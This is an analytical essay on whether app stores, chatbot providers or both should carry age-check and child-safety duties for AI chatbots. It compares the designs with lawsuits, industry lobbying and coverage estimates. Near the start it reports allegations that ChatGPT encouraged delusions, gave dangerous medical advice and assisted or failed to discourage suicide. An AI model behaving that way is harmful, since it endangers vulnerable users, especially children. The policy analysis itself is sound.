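In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Florida had sued in June. The states' central claim is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints cite conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage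 suicide. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

In a November 2025 court filing in the Raine family's case, OpenAI denied responsibility, argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT, and pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require providers to either check users' ages or protect all users, which will make it harder for them to rely on a consent term that nobody enforces.

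The states' suits rest mainly on general consumer protection law, which long predates chatbots. To win, a state normally has to prove that the company misled people or treated them unfairly. Under New York's new law, the attorney general will have to show only that a provider left one of the 12 features on without a proper age check.

Australia's regulator began by sending legal notices in October 2025 demanding information from the four AI companion companies it later reported on. Some of them have since improved their age checks. As far as is publicly known, the regulator hasn't fined any of the four under the new codes.

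## Choosing where the duty should sit

Adam's Law limits what a chatbot can say to a 15-year-old, while the Texas act has the app store ask her parent before she installs it. A lawmaker who hasn't chosen yet has three basic designs to compare:

- Store only: the store checks ages and asks parents to approve downloads, and the chatbot provider owes minors nothing extra.
- Provider only: the provider works out who is a minor and changes or refuses the conversation, without help from the store.
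- Split: the store or the phone's operating system supplies an age signal, and the provider must act on it.

Actual laws don't fit these designs exactly. Texas's act requires stores to tell developers each user's age category but doesn't set rules for how chatbot providers talk to minors, so it works much like the store-only design. New York's 2026 law is close to the provider-only design, and California splits the duty between stores and providers.

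### The case for the store

Meta has argued for store-level duties since at least November 2023, when its head of safety asked for a federal law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval whenever a teenager under 16 downloads an app (Davis, 2023, *Parenting in a Digital World Is Hard. Congress Can Make It Easier*). Her main argument now is that one age check is better than many. She points out that many teenagers have no government ID and that smaller platforms often lack the security to protect uploaded documents (Davis, 2026, *Why Social Media Bans Alone Can’t Solve the Age Verification Dilemma*). Meta, X and Snap made a similar case to South Dakota legislators, calling checks by each app "cumbersome and repetitive", according to Biometric Update's *Meta insists app stores, not apps, are the best place*.

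Some evidence supports the security argument. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had obtained ID images for about 70,000 accounts from a company that handled its age checks. Users had sent the images to appeal decisions about their age, as many people would under a provider-level duty. *App Store Accountability Act*, a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (2026) of a bill before the state's legislature, cites the breach as an example of the risk in any law that pushes companies to collect IDs.

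*The App Store Accountability Act would undermine privacy and parental choice*, published by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objects that app stores holding users' IDs would be "honeypots for hackers". Apple and Google already guard millions of payment cards, so they would probably protect IDs better than a small companion app company would. A breach at either would be less likely but much larger.

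The stores already link children's accounts to their parents'. Thayer notes that Federal Trade Commission orders from 2014 require both companies to get express, informed consent before charging for in-app purchases. He wants them to use the same tools for downloads.

In *App Store Accountability Act: Addressing the Chokepoints for Online Child Exploitation*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, imagines a girl whose parents tell her to wait until she is 13 to use Instagram. She downloads it anyway, and a man posing as a boy her age extorts her. Apple's Ask to Buy would have stopped the download if her parents had switched it on. But the Virginia study cites a 2025 survey in which only 47 percent of parents used parental controls on smartphones, and parents whose children spent the most time on screens used them least. A legal duty would also cover families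 who never open the settings, which is probably the best argument for requiring parental consent at the store.

Finally, enforcing a law against two powerful companies is easier than enforcing it against thousands of developers. The America First Policy Institute's *App Store Accountability Act* (2026), a model bill from a conservative think tank, would apply to stores with more than 5 million American users. It describes ratings as potentially "deceptive, vague, hidden" and inaccurate, but it mostly changes how they are presented. Ratings would have to be clear and prominent, and developers couldn't knowingly misrepresent them. Nobody would have to check the ratings, so a parent could still be shown a consent screen with a 9+ rating for an AI girlfriend app.

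### The case against the store

Apple's main objection is that a store-level duty would mean collecting data from everyone to protect a few. According to the Virginia study, Apple complained in October 2025 that Texans would have to hand over sensitive details to download any app, even one for weather or sports. Apple compares the store to a mall, where the shop that sells alcohol checks IDs but nobody has to give a birth date to enter the food court.

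Meta prefers to compare app stores to a theme park that checks IDs at the gate and not at each ride. Biometric Update's *Should app stores be responsible for age assurance* calls that metaphor "botched", and parks do measure children's height at individual rides.

Apple's early warnings about passports and Social Security numbers now look overstated, since many adults can confirm their age without an ID. But an adult with a new account and no credit card may still have to scan an ID, even to download a weather app.

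The objection is also weaker for chatbots than for apps in general. *App Stores vs. Platforms* (2025), from New America, a think tank that opposes store-level checks, argues that services should verify age only for content that the law restricts by age. The weather app would then not need to check ages. But a general assistant can talk about almost anything, so a provider-level duty could mean checking nearly all of its users.

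Provider checks have privacy costs too. OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from how they use ChatGPT, and Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* raises the concern that the company is collecting more and more data. People may prefer to show Apple a credit card once rather than have a chatbot company study their habits.

Consent fatigue is another common objection. People who see the same request repeatedly tend to approve it without reading it. A parent who has approved 20 games this month may not notice that the next request is for a companion chatbot. The Virginia study treats this as an open question, since nobody has measured how parents respond to compulsory requests.

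Store checks also don't cover websites. After Louisiana required age checks on pornographic websites, people searched less for the sites that complied and more for those that didn't, according to research cited in the Virginia study. Teenagers could likewise leave a chatbot app with reasonable safeguards for a role-play site with none. Reason Foundation warns that a store-level check would make parents think they had solved the problem.

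Both sides claim to defend small developers. Reason Foundation says store-level checks would force them to hire expensive age-check companies, while Meta says the same about checks by individual apps. Meta's argument is stronger, because under the Texas model the store checks ages and sends the result to the developer. But a calculator app's developer who learns that a user is under 13 may take on new duties under the federal children's privacy act. A chatbot provider has less reason to complain about this, since it ought to know whether a user is that young.

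### Who wants the duty to fall on whom

Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and the internet at the London School of Economics, describes "a kind of passing of the buck" in Tech Policy Press's *The Drive for Age Assurance is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators*, and the companies' positions mostly fit that description.

| Party | Where it wants the duty | Its interest |
|---|---|---|
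| Meta, X and Snap | The store | Another company would check ages and ask parents |
| Apple | The provider, with an age range if parents agree to share it | It would avoid liability for ages, consent and developers' conduct |
| Google | A split on California's model | Its store wouldn't have to verify ages or get consent |
| OpenAI | The provider, helped by an age signal | It already has age estimates and a version for teenagers |
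| Common Sense Media | The provider, with independent audits | No obvious commercial stake, though it has campaigned with OpenAI |
| National Center on Sexual Exploitation | The store | No obvious commercial stake |

Meta stated its position most plainly in court in March 2026, when Davis told a New Mexico jury that the company shouldn't invade users' privacy by checking their IDs but supports a federal law making app stores verify age (Salvatore, 2026, *App Stores Should Check Ages, Meta Exec Testifies*). *App Stores, Device Makers Thrust Into Age Verification Battle* (Jones, 2025) reports that Meta has backed both Utah's strict law and California's much looser one. The two laws have little in common except that under both, someone other than Meta establishes the user's age.

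Apple has lobbied just as hard in the other direction. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, met members of a House committee in December 2025 to argue that stores should trust parents to state a child's age. MacRumors' *Tim Cook Goes to Washington to Fight App Store Age Verification Legislation* reports that Apple has privacy concerns and also doesn't want to be legally responsible for verifying ages, obtaining consent or making developers follow the rules.

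Jones reports that Google called California's age-signal bill "one of the most thoughtful approaches we've seen thus far". Meta, OpenAI and Snap also supported it, while Hollywood studios opposed it, according to GigaLaw's *Calif. Age-Check Bill Supported by Tech Companies Signed Into Law* (2025).

OpenAI is the clearest example of a chatbot company asking for legal duties on itself. In January 2026 it joined Common Sense Media in supporting a California ballot measure that would have required age assurance and independent safety audits (Common Sense Media, 2026). In August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Newsom in support of Adam's Law, including its age checks and audits. In the same letter, OpenAI called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers, although the law switches most memory off by default. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that OpenAI's chief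 executive tried to speak to Newsom the week before the bill passed. OpenAI may sincerely favour the law, but a rule that resembles what it already does will cost smaller competitors more than it costs OpenAI.

Anthropic and Character.AI don't appear to have taken a clear public position on where the duty should sit. Since Anthropic bars minors from Claude and Character.AI bars them from open-ended chat, both companies have reason to want a reliable age signal from the store.

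Child-safety groups disagree about where the duty should sit. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation wants to stop the download, while Common Sense Media wants to change the product and make its maker pay for failures. When Meta agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement in August 2026, James Steyer called it "proof that the prospect of paying real money works" in Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026). The settlement shows that Meta preferred paying to continuing the trial, but it is too early to know whether children are safer as a result.

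### How many of 1,000 minors each design reaches

Suppose 1,000 minors use the same chatbot, and assume that:

- 600 use only the app and 400 use only the website
- 300 opened their accounts after the law took effect and 700 before, in the same proportions on the app and the web
- any check identifies 90 percent of the minors it covers

"Account" here means an app user's account with the store or a web user's account with the chatbot provider. Under a store-only law that covers new accounts, the store checks 30 percent of the 600 app users, or 180 people, and identifies 162 of them.

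| Design | New accounts only | All accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Store only | 162 | 540 |
| Provider only | 270 | 900 |
| Split: store's signal in the app, provider's check on the web | 270 | 900 |

Texas is in the top left cell. Utah and Alabama plan to move towards 540 by checking existing accounts. Adam's Law is meant to reach the bottom right cell, because it covers every user.

The split does no better than the provider-only design here because the example assumes equally accurate checks. Its advantage is that 600 of the 1,000 minors don't have to prove their age to the provider. It can also do much worse, identifying only 522 minors if the provider trusts a Texas-style signal in the app, does nothing about app users without one and checks everyone on the web.

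Applying the law to existing accounts makes the largest difference, more than tripling every total in the table. Raising the web's share from 40 to 60 percent cuts the store's best result from 540 to 360 but does not change the results for the other two designs. Lowering the accuracy from 90 to 70 percent reduces totals of 900 to 700.

The share of teenagers' chatbot use that happens on the web is still a guess. *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute brief, cites a British survey in which 90 percent of parents of 13-to-17-year-olds said their child went online with a phone, and 59 percent said their child used a laptop. But phones have browsers too, so the survey doesn't show how many teenagers use a chatbot's app.

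A law that covers existing accounts can still miss them in practice. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, puts the duty on the platforms. According to the Virginia study, University of Newcastle researchers surveyed adolescents three months later and found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, and between 54 and 68 percent were still using their old accounts. In a separate survey of children who still had access, only 4 to 5 percent had used a VPN (software that hides a user's location) or something similar. Most hadn't needed a workaround because the platforms had never identified their accounts.

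If chatbot providers did as badly, a provider-only law would reach at most about 150 of the 1,000, fewer than the Texas model. The result might be better, because teenagers have less reason to evade restrictions on a chatbot than to evade a ban. But a lawmaker who places the duty on providers for their wider coverage also needs a regulator that will test whether they carry out the checks.

Of the two gaps in Texas's law, the one for existing store accounts will shrink as children grow up, but the web gap won't close by itself. The average American child gets a smartphone at 11, according to Littlejohn (2026), so most children who had store accounts before the law took effect will be adults by about 2033.

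The minors in these totals also get different kinds of protection. When the store identifies a minor, a parent can approve or refuse the app, whereas a provider that identifies a minor can change every later conversation. If half of the 162 parents approved, 81 minors would use the same chatbot as adults unless the provider chose to restrict it.

### Comparing the three designs

| | Store only | Provider only | Split |
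|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | App downloads | App and web | App and web |
| Accuracy | Depends on who owns the account | Can use clues from the conversation, but quality varies | Can combine the signal with those clues |
| Privacy | The store checks people who only want harmless apps | Each provider collects IDs, selfies or behavioural data | Providers receive only an age range from app users |
| Small developers | Free age data, but more duties for harmless apps | Each must build or buy a check | Free age data in the app, but a separate check on the web |
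| Control over the conversation | None | Full | Full |
| Who answers for failure | The store for the check, the developer for misusing the result | The provider | Unclear unless the law decides |

For chatbots, splitting the duty between stores and providers seems the best of the three designs. Under the store-only design, the store can't control the conversation, and better age checks can't fix that. Winecoff and Cooper point out that a store can only block or allow a whole app, while a family may want to keep one feature for schoolwork and switch off another. The provider-only design works, but it makes people prove their age repeatedly, and the smallest companies would probably do it worst.

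Parents can also have a say without the app store. Adam's Law lets them adjust a chatbot's time limits and, for children under 16, disable access altogether, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Such controls could work on the website as well as in the app, but parents have to set them up with each provider, which many won't do.

California's age checks would be weaker for apps than for websites. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that app providers can mostly rely on the phone's unverified age signal. For websites, the state's proposed rules reject self-declaration and allow methods such as face scans and government ID. A 15-year-old who gave the phone a false birth date would be treated as an adult in the app but might have to pass a face scan in the browser. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring providers to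 check age themselves before unlocking sexual or romantic features in the app.

The harder problem with splitting the duty is deciding who is to blame when it fails. Suppose the phone wrongly reports that a 15-year-old is an adult, and the provider gives her the adult version. The phone's maker only had to ask for her age, and the provider relied on the answer, so each can blame the other. The America First Policy Institute's model bill would excuse a developer that relied on the store's data in good faith and met the bill's other conditions, although the developer could still be liable under other laws.

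Winecoff and Cooper would keep the main responsibility with the provider. They compare the provider to a restaurant, which buys from farmers and distributors but still answers for the food it serves. A provider could likewise choose its source of age data but would have to make sure the source was good enough. This would give providers a financial reason to look for mistakes.

That incentive matters because a provider can earn money from minors who pass as adults. Tech Policy Press' *AgeKey and the Potential Emergence of American Style Age Verification* asks why OpenAI would make its checks highly effective if it faced no liability for failure. It notes that a newspaper columnist got around the company's early parental controls in about five minutes. It also proposes making devices share their age signals with websites that must check ages, which would close much of the web gap.

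### Smaller duties for stores and phones

Winecoff and Cooper would put the signalling duty on the mobile operating system rather than the app store, partly because a rival store may not be installed when the owner sets up the phone. The system would send an age range only when an app asked for one, and would have to do so only for apps with a legal need to know. They would also limit the providers' duties to services that have many users or pose the greatest risks to young people. The second condition matters for companion chatbots because one with few users can still be among the most dangerous.

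ITIF's *App Stores Shouldn't Have to Parent the Internet* (2026) proposes a simpler signal, a "trustworthy child flag" that parents would switch on in the device's settings. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. Adults would not have to prove their age. In the example above, if parents used the flag as often as they now use phone controls (47 percent), it would reach about 470 of the 1,000, including web users and old accounts. That is nearly three times the Texas figure, though a child could avoid the flag by borrowing a laptop. The flag would also tend to miss the children who spend the most time on screens, because their parents use controls least.

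The Virginia study has the most practical proposals for stores. The state's bill, SB237, follows the Texas model. The commission didn't recommend adopting that or any other model yet, because no state has shown that one works. It thanks Google, Amazon and three technology trade groups for their help, alongside child-safety advocates and the bill's sponsor, so companies with a stake in the outcome were well represented. It suggests that lawmakers consider:

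- requiring a parent's consent only when an app's rating exceeds the child's age category, or when the app involves purchases
- giving parents one dashboard, where they could approve every app up to a chosen rating or require a request each time
- having an independent body audit ratings and content descriptions
- giving users an obvious way to report a wrong rating or misleading description to the store
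- making stores publish how many minors' accounts they verify, how many consent requests parents grant or refuse, how many downloads the store blocks, and what happens to complaints

The consent rule would spare parents many pointless requests. Elena, the 15-year-old from the earlier examples, could download a free homework helper rated 9+ without asking, but would need approval for the general assistant rated 16+. She would probably also need approval for ChatGPT, despite its 13+ rating, because the app sells subscriptions. The purchase condition could matter more than the rating for popular chatbots.

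A free, friendly companion chatbot rated 9+ would need no consent. An audit wouldn't necessarily change that, since the rating could be correct under Apple's questionnaire, which doesn't cover emotional dependence. Virginia would need to make emotional dependence a factor in the rating, or require consent for every companion chatbot whatever its rating. The proposal also doesn't resolve Apple's main objection, that a store can't tell which downloads need consent until it knows which users are minors.

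Publishing figures on parental approvals and rating complaints would be useful under any design. If parents approved 98 percent of requests within seconds, that would suggest they weren't reading them. If a store received 500 complaints about companion apps' ratings and changed only three ratings, a regulator could ask why it left the rest alone. None of the American accountability or age-signal acts requires stores to report such data.

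### What a store could check about an AI product

A store can't reasonably certify that a chatbot is safe. It doesn't control the model, and it shouldn't read private conversations to find out how a friendship with a machine has affected a particular child. But it could do more than look at the questionnaire and try the app for a few minutes. A law could require it to check:

- whether the store rating is at least as high as the minimum age in the developer's terms
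- whether the restricted version appears when the store sends the app a test signal for a 13-to-15-year-old
- whether the report button works, and whether the chatbot gives a crisis line when a test user mentions suicide
- whether the provider has the safety documents the law already requires, such as the risk assessment under Adam's Law, and has updated them since the last major model change
- how often the chatbot fails a standard set of prompts sent from ordinary accounts after approval

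The first four take little effort, and a reviewer could do most of them with a checklist. The test signal would be especially informative because it shows whether the provider acts on the age it receives.

Repeated testing would take more work. Deepsee.io counted 2,882 AI character and companion apps on the App Store. Testing for a harm rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 replies per app, as worked out earlier, so one round for all of them would take about 8.6 million replies. People couldn't read that many, but software could send the prompts and grade most of the answers, with people reviewing the doubtful ones. A store could begin with the apps that have the most users or complaints.

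Apple and Google would also be testing their competitors, and a failed test could keep a rival to Siri AI or Gemini out of the store. The Virginia commission's approach to rating audits would help, because a qualified third party other than the store or the developer would do the testing. It would cover the most downloaded apps, apps with many complaints, apps that have changed significantly, or a random sample. The same auditor could test the stores' own assistants.

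Someone should audit the age checks as well. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls for rigorous tests of OpenAI's age-prediction system. A store could help by asking a provider for its age check's error rates and showing them next to the age rating on the app's page.

A law that gives stores these tasks should also limit their liability. A store that skipped the test signal or ignored 500 complaints would be liable for that failure. If the store did the checks properly and the chatbot later encouraged a child to hurt herself, the chatbot's provider would be liable for the conversation.
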